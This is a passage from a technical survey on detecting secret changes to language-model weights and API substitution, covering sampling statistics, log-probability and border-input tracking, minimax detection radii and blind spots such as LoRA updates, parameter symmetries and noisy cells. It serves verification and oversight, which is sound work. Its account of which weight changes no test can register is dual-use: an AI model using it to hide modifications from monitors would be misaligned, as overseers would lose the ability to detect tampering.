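Suppose only two tokens have any real chance. Their scores differ by g, and this gap changes by j per unit of weight change. The less likely token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(g/τ)), and the formula becomes

SNR = (j/τ) × √(p(1 − p))

Lowering the temperature increases the first factor but reduces the second, because the less likely token almost disappears. The best compromise is τ ≈ g/2.4, at which the less likely token still appears in about 8% of responses. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.66 × j/g, and with 5% for both errors the radius is about

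5g / (j × √n)

The label test of the previous section can't register changes in this direction smaller than g/j, the margin divided by its sensitivity. With 2,500 random samples, the radius is a tenth of g/j, because a change far too small to make the less likely token the more likely one still alters how often it appears.

This approximation works only when n is well above 150. With 1,000 samples, a change of the calculated size has a miss rate of about 3% if it narrows the gap and 8% if it widens it, instead of 5% in both cases. With 150 samples, the miss rate for a widening gap is roughly 20%, because the less likely token should appear only about 12 times and its count cannot fall by much.

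### Tied tokens

As the temperature approaches zero, what happens depends on whether the top tokens are tied. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest score. If two or more tokens share the highest score, it grows without limit for almost every direction of change. The exceptions are directions that move all the tied scores equally. For two tokens and j = 1, the ratio behaves as follows:

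| Temperature | SNR with a gap of 1 | SNR with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 |

At a temperature of 0.05, the tied prompt would need about a hundred million times fewer samples than the other one. At low enough temperatures, the 1/√n law stops describing the tied case, because even a tiny change makes the model pick one token almost every time. The radius then depends mainly on the temperature. For example, if the temperature is 0.01 and a weight change opens a gap of 0.05 between two tied tokens, the leading token has a probability of 99.3%. A test that takes six samples and raises an alarm when all six are the same would flag an untouched model 3% of the time and miss the changed model 4% of the time.

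Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with tied top tokens *border inputs*. If scores were exact real numbers, ties would practically never occur, but the team found many, which they attribute to rounding and to numerical noise in the servers. At a temperature of exactly zero, this noise presumably supplies the randomness that a higher temperature would, by determining which of two nearly equal tokens scores higher.

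### Log-probability tracking and TinyChange

Some services return the chosen token along with *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log-probabilities carry much more information than the token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use them to detect changes with single-token prompts and single-token responses. They tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, where each endpoint is one model served by one provider. They found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach return log-probabilities.

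If log-probabilities were exactly reproducible, one sample would be enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why they usually aren't. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects the rounding. An answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

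The log-probability test sends the prompt "x" ten times to establish a reference and ten more times later. It averages each token's log-probability within each set, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets' averages. It repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recalculates the difference to find out how large a difference chance can produce. This *permutation test* doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed.

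To measure sensitivity, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. Its first version has 58 variants of each of five open models, which have between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. The alterations are pruning, random noise, and 1 to 512 steps of fine-tuning on one conversation per step, either of the full model or by LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. The paper compares three tests on all the variants:

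| Test | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (MET) | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the probability that a changed model gives a larger measured difference than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The confidence intervals of the first two tests overlap widely, but the tests clearly differ in sensitivity to pruning. MET reached an AUC of 0.9 only when pruning removed half the weights, while MMLU-ALG reached it at a sixteenth and log-probability tracking at a thousandth or less.

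If the measured differences followed normal distributions of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.9 would miss 43% of changes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reducing the misses to 5% at the same false-alarm rate would require an AUC of 0.99 and, by the 1/√n law, about 3.3 times as many samples. The benchmark averages mix easy variants with hard ones, so they can't be converted into a single radius.

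LoRA fine-tuning was difficult for all three tests. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of fine-tuning moved the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found much smaller changes for LoRA:

| Steps | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less. If the model were equally sensitive in both directions, detecting the LoRA step equally well would take about nine million times as many samples. The paper attributes the smaller movement to LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes, since the best low-rank approximation of a full update is shorter than the update itself. This explains why the LoRA step was smaller, but probably not why it was 3,000 times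 smaller. LoRA also altered only the attention layers in this benchmark. Rounding may have contributed too, since the updates used the 16-bit format bfloat16. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00006 apart, so a much smaller update leaves a weight of that size unchanged.

### Border-input tracking

The 2026 method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking or B3IT, works without log-probabilities. It has two stages:

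1. **Preparation.** The verifier sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For each prompt kept, 50 more samples establish the reference distribution.
2. **Detection.** The verifier samples the kept prompts again and checks whether a token has appeared or disappeared.

If the original model is equally likely to produce either of two tokens and the changed model always produces one of them, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference samples show that same token. False alarms are a bigger problem. With three new samples, an unchanged model produces the same token every time on a border input in a quarter of checks, and the absence of the other token triggers an alarm. With ten new samples, this happens in only 0.2% of checks.

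The experiments combine five border inputs and replace the strict rule with a graded measure, the average *total variation distance*. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times. This is plausible because a weight change may, by chance, barely change the gap in one prompt.

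Chauvin and colleagues tested border-input tracking on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion weights. With five prompts and three new samples per prompt, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year in hourly checks, again at GPT-4.1 prices. MET, which the team also ran at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border-input tracking detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking was slightly better overall, so border inputs are most useful when a service doesn't provide log-probabilities.

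The method also depends on finding border inputs. On 131 live endpoints covering 78 models, a search of 1,000 prompts found at least one for 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that must reason before they answer raised this to 78%. At a temperature of exactly zero, many endpoints also behaved differently than their behaviour just above zero would suggest. The team suspects that providers treat zero as a special case.

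In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to a larger one. The other endpoints have no complete record of what their providers did, so how many changes the method missed is unknown. At these endpoints' actual prices, hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

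### Differences that averaging cannot remove

The 1/√n law applies when the noise in each sample is independent. Some differences between honest systems are fixed, so averaging over more samples does not reduce them.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested identical weights on six inference engines, the programs that run a trained model. They set the temperature to zero, used the same hardware throughout, and repeated every test with twelve random seeds. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with one engine and 61.87% with another. Each engine produced the same score with all twelve seeds, so more seeds would not have narrowed the 16.6-point gap.

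The effect on the radius is easy to calculate. Suppose an honest provider's choice of software can shift a score by up to b in either direction. The verifier has to raise the threshold by b to avoid false alarms, and a tamperer's shift may start from −b. The smallest reliably detectable shift is therefore 2b + 3.29 × σ/√n. With σ = 0.01 and b = 0.005, this gives:

| Samples | Detectable shift, no offset | Detectable shift, offset up to 0.005 |
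|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0329 | 0.0429 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |

With the offset, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduces the detectable shift by less than a quarter, and no number of samples reduces it below 0.01.

A similar limit applies to detecting providers who secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) count how many responses would be very unusual for the advertised model. Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, so the team simulates 16 to 19 honest configurations and sets the threshold high enough for all of them. More requests usually help. When 10% of the responses came from the model's previous release, hosted by an outside provider, doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%. But when the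 same release ran on the developer's own platform and the responses were long, the detection rate never exceeded 7% with 100, 200 or 400 requests, even when a quarter of the responses came from the substitute. Presumably this substitute produced no more unusual responses than some honest configurations did, so extra requests raised both counts together.

An auditor can instead compare the service with a single trusted reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five simple multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests, costing $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. But a change of settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the same. Extra samples make these false alarms more likely, because they lower the threshold without reducing the difference caused by the settings.

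At the other extreme, a model's responses may have no noise at all. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses, though all 80 matched for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. Repeating a prompt on such a system gives no new information, so the verifier can compare one answer exactly with the reference and should use any remaining queries on different probes.

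### Drift and repeated tests

Collecting more samples also takes time, during which a provider may update its software or hardware. Reference answers that are months old may differ from today's for harmless reasons. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared each window of 24 hourly samples with the one just before it. This allows for gradual drift, but it would also tend to miss tampering done in many small steps over several weeks. They do not try to separate software changes from model changes, since either can affect users. In a test meant only for weights, the software changes would count as false alarms.

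Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, hourly tests of an unchanged model produce about 438 a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the verifier can divide the 5% equally among the 8,760 tests. This raises z_α from 1.645 to 4.39 and makes the radius 1.8 times as large. Restoring the original radius takes 3.4 times as many samples per test.

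The log-probability monitoring used a much stricter rule. It ran about 375,000 hourly tests on 189 endpoints, a combined 43 years of monitoring. A 5% rule would have flagged about 19,000 of those tests by chance. The team reported a change only if the measured difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If the differences were normally distributed, a threshold of 12 standard deviations would make the radius about four times as large as a threshold of 1.645 would. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

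A verifier who tests after every new sample with a fixed 5% threshold will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) avoids this with a betting scheme. The test sends each new prompt to the original model and the one under test, scores both responses for some behaviour, and updates an imaginary gambler's wealth according to a bet that the models differ. It raises an alarm when the wealth exceeds 1/α times the starting stake, which is 20 times for α = 5%. If the models behave alike, the bets are not profitable on average, and the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The verifier can also set how large a difference to tolerate.

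For monitoring without a planned end, even a 5% lifetime risk of a false alarm may not be the most useful target. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the usual measure, the *average run length*, which is the average time before a false alarm. It is 20 hours for independent hourly tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the choice of threshold as a balance between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change. CUSUM, an established method, adds up deviations over time so that small but persistent shifts eventually trigger an alarm. Its average delay roughly follows the same inverse-square law, so a weight change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

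## How the number of weights changes the radius

The radius in the previous section doesn't depend on the number of weights, because the verifier there knows the direction of the change. A verifier who doesn't know which weights have changed has to check all of them, and each reading adds noise. The smallest change this verifier can reliably detect grows with the fourth root of the number of weights.

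Suppose the verifier can read every weight directly, but each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The verifier reads each of the d weights n times, averages the readings and subtracts the reference weight. For weight i, this leaves the change δᵢ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

For a verifier who must detect changes in every direction, the guaranteed detection radius is the *separation radius* introduced earlier, with β as the highest miss rate over all changes of at least that length. The minimax separation radius is the smallest that any test can achieve. Marteau and Sapatinas (2018), in *A unified treatment for non-asymptotic and asymptotic approaches to minimax signal detection*, use a particular test to set an upper limit on it and set a lower limit by proving that every test fails at some shorter length.

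### Adding up the squares

A verifier with no idea of the direction can square all d differences and add them up. In an untouched network, the sum contains only noise. Measured in units of σ²/n, it averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). A change of length r raises the average by nr²/σ². For large d the sum is close to normally distributed, and the change hardly affects its spread, so the test reaches both target error rates when

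n × r²/σ² = (z_α + z_β) × √(2d)

With 5% for both errors, solving for r gives

r ≈ 2.16 × d^(1/4) × σ/√n

For a network with 10⁸ weights, the sum of squares is 100,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14,100. The alarm threshold is about 23,300 above the average, and the detection radius is 216σ/√n. A change of that length raises the sum by 46,500, or less than 0.05%. If the verifier knew the direction of the change, the radius would be only 3.29σ/√n. Without knowing the direction, the verifier would need about 4,300 times as many readings to reach that smaller radius.

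Spread evenly, however, a change of length 216σ/√n moves each weight by only about 0.02σ/√n, a fiftieth of the noise in its averaged reading. As the number of weights increases, the total radius grows while the average change per weight shrinks:

| Number of weights | Radius, in units of σ/√n | Average change per weight, in the same units |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 22 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 68 | 0.068 |
| 10⁸ | 216 | 0.022 |
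| 10¹⁰ | 682 | 0.0068 |

If a tamperer moves all the weights in a network by the same amount, a network with 10⁸ weights has 10,000 times as many squared changes to add up as one with 10⁴, but the standard deviation of the sum is only 100 times as large. The test can therefore detect squared changes that are 100 times smaller, which means changes to each weight that are 10 times smaller. The total length of the change is the change per weight times √d, and √d is 100 times larger, so the smallest detectable length is 10 times larger.

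### Why a random change is hard to find

There is a standard argument that no test can do better than the sum of squares, even though the sum ignores so much of the data. In this argument, a tamperer tosses a coin for each of the d weights to decide whether to raise or lower it by ρ/√d. The change always has length ρ, but the verifier doesn't know which weights went up and which went down.

From the verifier's point of view, each averaged reading then comes from an equal mixture of two bell curves, one shifted slightly up and the other slightly down. If the shift is much smaller than the noise, this mixture is nearly identical to a single bell curve that is very slightly wider than noise alone would produce. The two shifts cancel on average, leaving only the extra width as evidence.

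Kim (2026), in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, measures this evidence by relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. If the verifier knew how the coins fell, the total evidence would be proportional to nρ²/σ², however many weights shared the change. Kim proves that without this knowledge the total is at most ¾ × n²ρ⁴/(dσ⁴). This bound shrinks as d grows, so a change of the same length is harder to detect when it is spread over more weights. The evidence remains weak until ρ approaches d^(1/4) × σ/√n, which matches the rate of the test on summed squares.

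Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit (2017) give a version of the argument with usable constants in *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in R^d*. With 10⁸ weights, it implies that no test with error rates of 5% can have a radius below about 130σ/√n, though the true limit is higher. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) note in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that the test on summed squares has the best worst-case detection rate against all changes of at least a given length. No test can therefore improve on 216σ/√n without further knowledge about the change.

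The guarantee covers every weight change of a given length, including random changes that would be of little use to a tamperer.

### Detecting a change without locating it

The verifier could also try to estimate the change to each weight. The error in this estimate has a length of about σ√(d/n), which for 10⁸ weights is 10,000σ/√n, or 46 times the detection radius. A change at the detection radius increases the length of the measured difference from about 10,000 to 10,002, in units of σ/√n. Noise alone varies this length by only about 0.7, so the increase is enough to trigger an alarm, but the verifier learns almost nothing about which weights changed. A verifier who wants to repair the network or find out what the tamperer intended needs a much larger change or far more readings.

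The detection radius also depends on which changes the owner permits. Blanchard and colleagues study permitted sets that are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. One test works for all these sets. The verifier draws a ball around the measured weights, large enough to contain the true weights with high probability, and raises an alarm if the ball contains no permitted weights. The test's detection radius is about twice the estimation error, or 20,000σ/√n in the example, but many sets allow a test with a much smaller radius.

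Suppose the owner permits every change up to length R. A change must then exceed R by some margin before the verifier can reliably detect it, and this margin shrinks as R increases. For the test on summed squares, the margin is 216σ/√n when R = 0 but only 23σ/√n when R = 1,000σ/√n, because going slightly beyond a large R adds a lot to the squared length. A generous limit is still no safer, since a tamperer can make any change shorter than R.

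If a single flat surface separates permitted from forbidden changes, only the direction perpendicular to it matters, and the radius is of the order σ/√n for any number of weights. At the other extreme, the owner allows any weight to decrease but none to increase, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that the radius is then close to the estimation error, apart from logarithmic factors. Both permitted sets are infinitely large, so the size of a set does not determine how hard it is to test.

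### The effect of stricter error rates

Kim's main result shows how the radius depends on both error rates. Apart from constant factors, and in units where σ = 1, the minimax separation radius is the larger of

(d × J/n²)^(1/4) and (J/n)^(1/2)

where J = (1 − α − β) × ln[(1 − α)(1 − β)/(αβ)]. The expression without d is the cost of detecting a change even in a known direction. The expression with d becomes the larger one as soon as d exceeds J. With 5% for both errors, J is 5.3, and with one in a billion for both it is still only 41. Any practical neural network has far more weights than that, so the number of weights always matters when the direction is unknown.

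The same result shows that stricter error rates increase the radius relatively little in a large network, because the radius depends on the fourth root of J instead of its square root. With 10⁸ weights, reducing both error rates from 5% to one in a billion raises the radius from 216 to about 412 units. For a known direction, the same reduction raises it from 3.3 to 12.

Older proofs usually give a lower limit that depends only on α + β, the sum of the false-alarm rate and the permitted miss rate. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5% and the permitted miss rate falls from 1% to one in a billion, the sum only falls from 6% to about 5%, so these limits barely change, although the task becomes much harder. Kim's proof keeps the two error rates separate and so gives the correct dependence on each.

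### Changes to only a few weights

A tamperer may alter only a few weights, or even just one. If only one weight has changed, squaring and adding all 10⁸ differences mostly adds noise. The verifier can instead raise an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% across 10⁸ weights, the threshold has to be about 6.2σ/√n, and a single weight then has to move by about 8σ/√n for reliable detection. The threshold grows slowly with the number of weights d, roughly as √(2 ln d), and is only 6.9σ/√n for 10¹⁰ weights.

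Neither test suits every kind of change. The following table gives the length at which each test detects a change with 5% error rates, in units of σ/√n, if the tamperer moves a certain number of the 10⁸ weights by equal amounts:

| Weights changed | Sum of squares | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 216 | 278 |
| 1,000,000 | 216 | 1,690 |
| 100,000,000 | 216 | 8,000 |

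The sum of squares depends only on the total length of the change, not on how many weights changed. The largest difference is very sensitive to a change concentrated in a few weights but almost insensitive to one spread over the whole network, because no single reading stands out.

In this example, the sum of squares becomes the better test at about 5,300 changed weights, roughly half of √d. In the theory, too, the boundary lies at √d, apart from a constant factor. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* gives the known minimax radius for changes to at most s entries with equal noise. Apart from constant factors, it is

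- d^(1/4) × σ/√n if s is at least √d;
- √(s × ln(1 + d/s²)) × σ/√n if s is smaller.

Knowing that a tamperer changed at most ten of the 10⁸ weights therefore helps a great deal, but knowing only that they changed at most a million hardly helps.

A verifier who doesn't know s can run both tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. This raises the radius of the test on summed squares only from 216 to 226, and the radius for a single weight by about 0.1. According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, for large d the test on the largest difference is optimal up to about d^(1/4) changed weights, and the test on summed squares is optimal from about √d upwards. For 10⁸ weights, these limits are 100 and 10,000, and running both tests leaves a weakness between them.

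Suppose a tamperer moves 1,000 weights by 3σ/√n each, so that the whole change has length 95σ/√n. The sum of squares rises by 9,000, which is less than its standard deviation. The test on the largest difference detects the change only about half the time. But the verifier could count how many readings differ from their reference by more than 5σ/√n. Noise alone produces about 57 of these, with a standard deviation of 7.6, and the tampering adds about 23. The count is three standard deviations above what noise alone would produce, although hardly any of the readings would be suspicious individually.

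*Higher criticism*, which the statistician John Tukey introduced in class notes in 1976, tries every possible cut-off. At each one, it subtracts the number of readings expected beyond the cut-off from noise alone from the number observed, then divides the difference by its standard deviation. It uses the largest result across all cut-offs. Because it tries so many, its alarm threshold has to be higher than for a single count. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that, for large d, the method succeeds over the same range of sparse changes as the likelihood ratio test, but does not require knowing how many entries changed or by how much.

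The radius also depends on how the size of a change is measured. In *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015) find a rate of d^(1/4)/√n for Euclidean length and √(ln(d)/n) for the largest entry. The second rate is smaller, but that doesn't mean the verifier detects more changes. A change that moves all 10⁸ weights by one unit of σ/√n has a Euclidean length of 10,000 units, far beyond the radius of 216, but its largest entry is only 1 unit, well below the 8 required for a guarantee in that measure.

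In their model, only a fraction ε of the samples come from the shifted distribution. For tamper tests, this would correspond to a host that uses the altered weights only some of the time. The average change is then ε times the actual change, so the radius is 1/ε times as large. If a host uses the altered weights for one reading in ten, the change has to be about ten times as large before the test on summed squares detects it.

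### A tamperer who sees the noise first

So far, the tamperer has chosen the change without knowing the noise. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) considers a tamperer who sees the noise before choosing the change, and finds such changes much harder to detect than fixed or random ones. Mendelson and colleagues calculate that when this tamperer may add any vector of at least a certain length, the detectability radius is about 2√d times the standard deviation of the noise. For d = 10⁸ entries, this is 20,000 standard deviations, compared with 216 for a tamperer who has to choose in advance.

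The adversary can add −2X to the noise vector X, turning it into −X. X and −X are equally likely, so no test can tell which is genuine. The length of X is close to √d, so the added vector has a length of about 2√d. Adding a much longer vector makes the result longer than genuine noise, which a test can easily detect.

Seeing the noise is much less useful to an adversary who can alter only a few entries. The best strategy is to reverse the s largest entries, which gives a radius of order √(s × ln(ed/s)), where e is 2.718. For a single entry out of d = 10⁸, the radius is about 12 standard deviations instead of 8.

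Restricting the adversary in other ways can also help the verifier. Huang considers an adversary who must shift every entry by exactly r but can choose each direction after seeing the noise. The test adds up cos(πx/r) over all the entries x. Moving x by r in either direction reverses the sign of the cosine, so the whole sum changes sign whatever the adversary chooses. For 10⁸ entries, this detects shifts of about 0.76 standard deviations per entry, a total length of about 7,600 standard deviations. The idea comes from a test in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* that treats each entry as a coin toss.

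In most tamper tests, the noise arises when the verifier reads the weights, after the tampering is finished, so the smaller radius applies. The exception is noise already fixed in the device. Suppose a manufacturer writes weights to a chip with small random errors, and the verifier knows the intended weights but not the errors. A tamperer who has the chip can measure the errors and design a change around them. Repeated readings don't help the verifier, because the errors are the same every time. The solution is to record the chip's actual weights before it leaves the factory and use them as the reference.

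### When the noise model is realistic

The model of independent noise probably fits analog memory best. Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and read it by measuring a current, which fluctuates between readings, largely independently in each cell. The model also suits other physical measurements of stored weights if each weight has its own reading and its own noise.

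The test on summed squares detects such a small effect that slight departures from the noise model can cause false alarms. If a temperature change raises every averaged reading by 0.02σ/√n, the resulting difference has length 200σ/√n, almost the full detection radius. Subtracting the average difference from all the readings removes this shift, but it also hides tampering that moves every weight by the same amount.

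An error in σ has a similar effect. With 10⁸ weights, underestimating σ by 0.023% raises the normalized sum of squares as much as a change at the detection radius does. A verifier with at least two readings per weight can avoid most of this problem by splitting the readings into two halves and averaging each half. For each weight, it multiplies the two averages' differences from the reference, then adds up the products over all weights. Independent noise adds zero to this sum on average, whatever σ is, while a real change still adds its squared length. This method makes the detection radius about 19% larger because each half contains fewer readings.

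Cells may also differ in how noisy they are. In *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models*, the radius for changes spread over many cells is proportional to the fourth root of the sum of σᵢ⁴, where σᵢ is the noise of cell i, so the noisiest cells dominate the sum. If 1% of the cells are ten times as noisy as the rest, the radius is about 3.2 times as large as it would be without them, and a tamperer who knows which cells they are can hide changes in them.

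The model is wrong for an exact digital copy. Reading a file twice gives the same bits, so σ and the radius are both zero, however many weights the network has. A direct comparison or a cryptographic hash will detect a change to a single bit. Rounding in a quantized copy is also the same at every reading, so it isn't random noise. A verifier who knows the rounding rule can apply it to the reference weights and compare the results exactly. Changes made by permitted fine-tuning don't fit the model either, because the same training data influence many weights at once and the changes are therefore not independent. Using the typical size of such a change as σ doesn't give a radius with known error rates.

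## Changes the probes cannot register, and secret random checks

A verifier who cannot read the weights has to infer changes from the model's answers. If each of k probes returns c numbers, the test compares kc numbers, usually far fewer than the model's d weights. Some weight changes then leave every answer unchanged, so no threshold gives the test a guaranteed finite detection radius over all directions. To get one, the verifier has to rule out most kinds of change in advance or check something the tamperer could not predict.

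### Counting the directions

The Jacobian of the answers has kc rows and d columns. If kc is smaller than d, the Jacobian maps at least d − kc independent directions of weight change to zero, so the guaranteed detection radius is infinite.

For a language model with 7 billion weights that returns a score for each of 32,000 tokens, the verifier needs at least 7,000,000,000/32,000 = 218,750 probes before changes in every direction could register. Many models of this size require more because they compute the 32,000 scores from only 4,096 internal numbers in the last layer, and the earlier weights affect the scores only through those numbers. One probe therefore gives at most 4,096 independent measurements of the earlier weights, and covering them all takes at least 1.7 million probes.

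Probes can also duplicate one another. For ReLU networks with a single output, *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves that the number of independent rows in the Jacobian cannot exceed the rank of an "activation matrix", which describes the paths through the network that each probe activates. For example, if a network's input is one number, its output is a straight line as long as the same neurons stay active. Two probes determine the line, so a third that activates the same neurons adds nothing. For an input image of 28 × 28 pixels, at most 785 probes are useful for each pattern of active neurons.

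Moving the weights in a direction with no first-order effect could still change the answers through higher-order effects, but a tamperer can usually correct for this. If the rows of the Jacobian are linearly independent and the answers depend smoothly on the weights, the implicit function theorem guarantees a curved surface of dimension d − kc through the reference weights on which every answer stays exactly the same. The tamperer can move the weights along this surface for at least some distance.

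### Changes that no probe can register

Even a verifier with unlimited probes cannot detect small weight changes in some directions. In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) prove that a ReLU network with at least one hidden layer always has more weights than independent directions in which a small weight change alters its function.

Their first example has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which makes seven weights. For some weights, the output is a line with two bends, and five numbers describe it completely: the positions of the bends, two slopes and a starting height. The weights can therefore move in two of the seven directions without changing the output. For other weights, the output is zero up to a single bend and then rises steadily, so two numbers describe it and five directions have no effect. The same architecture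 can have more or fewer undetectable changes depending on its current weights.

Many of these hidden directions come from symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey:

- **Reordering.** Two neurons in a hidden layer can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. According to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), this also applies to the feedforward blocks of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.
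- **Rescaling.** In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing.
- **Attention.** A transformer decides which tokens to combine by multiplying "queries" by "keys". In the standard design, any invertible matrix applied to the queries cancels out if the keys receive the matching inverse. With 128 numbers per query, this gives 16,384 free directions in every attention head.

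Such changes can be very large. Suppose the weights of each neuron in a layer form a vector of length 1, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. If every neuron moves to a new position in the layer, the weight change is about 1.4 times as long as the layer's weights, but the outputs stay the same.

The reordering may not matter to an owner who cares only about behaviour, but it does matter to a white-box verifier who looks for a watermark at particular positions in the weights. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues point out in *Find the Lady* (2024) that several such watermarks become unreadable after a reordering, although the mark is still there. To restore the order, they compare the direction of each original neuron's weights with that of every neuron in the altered network and pair the most similar ones. Even after they added noise as large as the typical spread of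 a layer's weights, this method put every neuron back in place in eight of the nine architectures they tested. In the ninth, an object detector that the noise had badly damaged, it restored 76% of the neurons.

Matching neurons by the direction of their weight vectors ignores the vectors' length. If a tamperer multiplies one neuron's weights by 1.5, the match stays perfect, but De Sousa Trias and colleagues prove that the neuron's output changes. The verifier should therefore restore the neurons' order first and then measure any remaining change in the weights.

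### Largest, average and smallest sensitivity

A tamper test has a largest, an average and a smallest sensitivity, and each leads to a different radius. The largest gives the no-alarm radius and the smallest gives the guaranteed detection radius. The average describes what happens to a change in a random direction. Its root-mean-square value is ‖J‖_F/√d, where ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. A random change typically reaches the threshold when its length is about

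T√d / ‖J‖_F

In the earlier two-weight example, the squared entries add up to 26, so this length is 0.1 × √2/√26 ≈ 0.028. Exactly half of all directions trigger the alarm at that length. About 90% do at a length of 0.1, and all of them do once the length reaches 0.169.

The gap between the three becomes enormous in a large model. Suppose a test measures 100 numbers from a model with 7 billion weights, and its sensitivity is 5 in each of the 100 directions that register at all:

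| Sensitivity used | Radius with two weights | Radius with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.028 | 167 |
| Smallest | 0.169 | infinite |

The average is a reasonable guide to accidental changes such as rounding errors, which are unlikely to favour any one direction. It is also easier to measure than the two extremes, because sampling random directions gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared sensitivity. An experiment that adds random noise to the weights and reports how often a test detects it measures this average, so its result is of very little use to a verifier facing a tamperer who chooses the direction.

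### Restricting the possible changes

A verifier who can rule out most directions of change may need only a few probes. In the two-weight example, the first probe alone has an infinite radius because changes to the two weights can cancel. If the tamperer can alter just one weight, the answer moves by at least 3 per unit of change, and the radius is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033.

The same reasoning works for larger models. If a customer may adjust 1,000 adapter weights while a trusted system locks the rest, the probes need to cover only 1,000 directions, and one probe that returns 32,000 scores could in principle cover them all. The radius is T divided by the smallest sensitivity among those directions.

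Limiting the number of altered weights helps less if the verifier doesn't know which ones they are. To register every change to at most m weights, every set of m columns of the Jacobian has to be independent, which requires at least m measured numbers. A test that measures 100 numbers can therefore cover changes to 100 weights at best. A tamperer who can write to the whole file has no reason to respect the limit, so something other than the test has to enforce it.

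### What secrecy buys

A verifier that can compute with the weights can test them for changes without keeping a full reference copy. It draws k secret lists of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution. For each list g, it records the sum g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_dw_d, called a *random projection* of the weights. It later repeats the calculation on the weights under test and raises an alarm if any of the k sums has changed by more than T.

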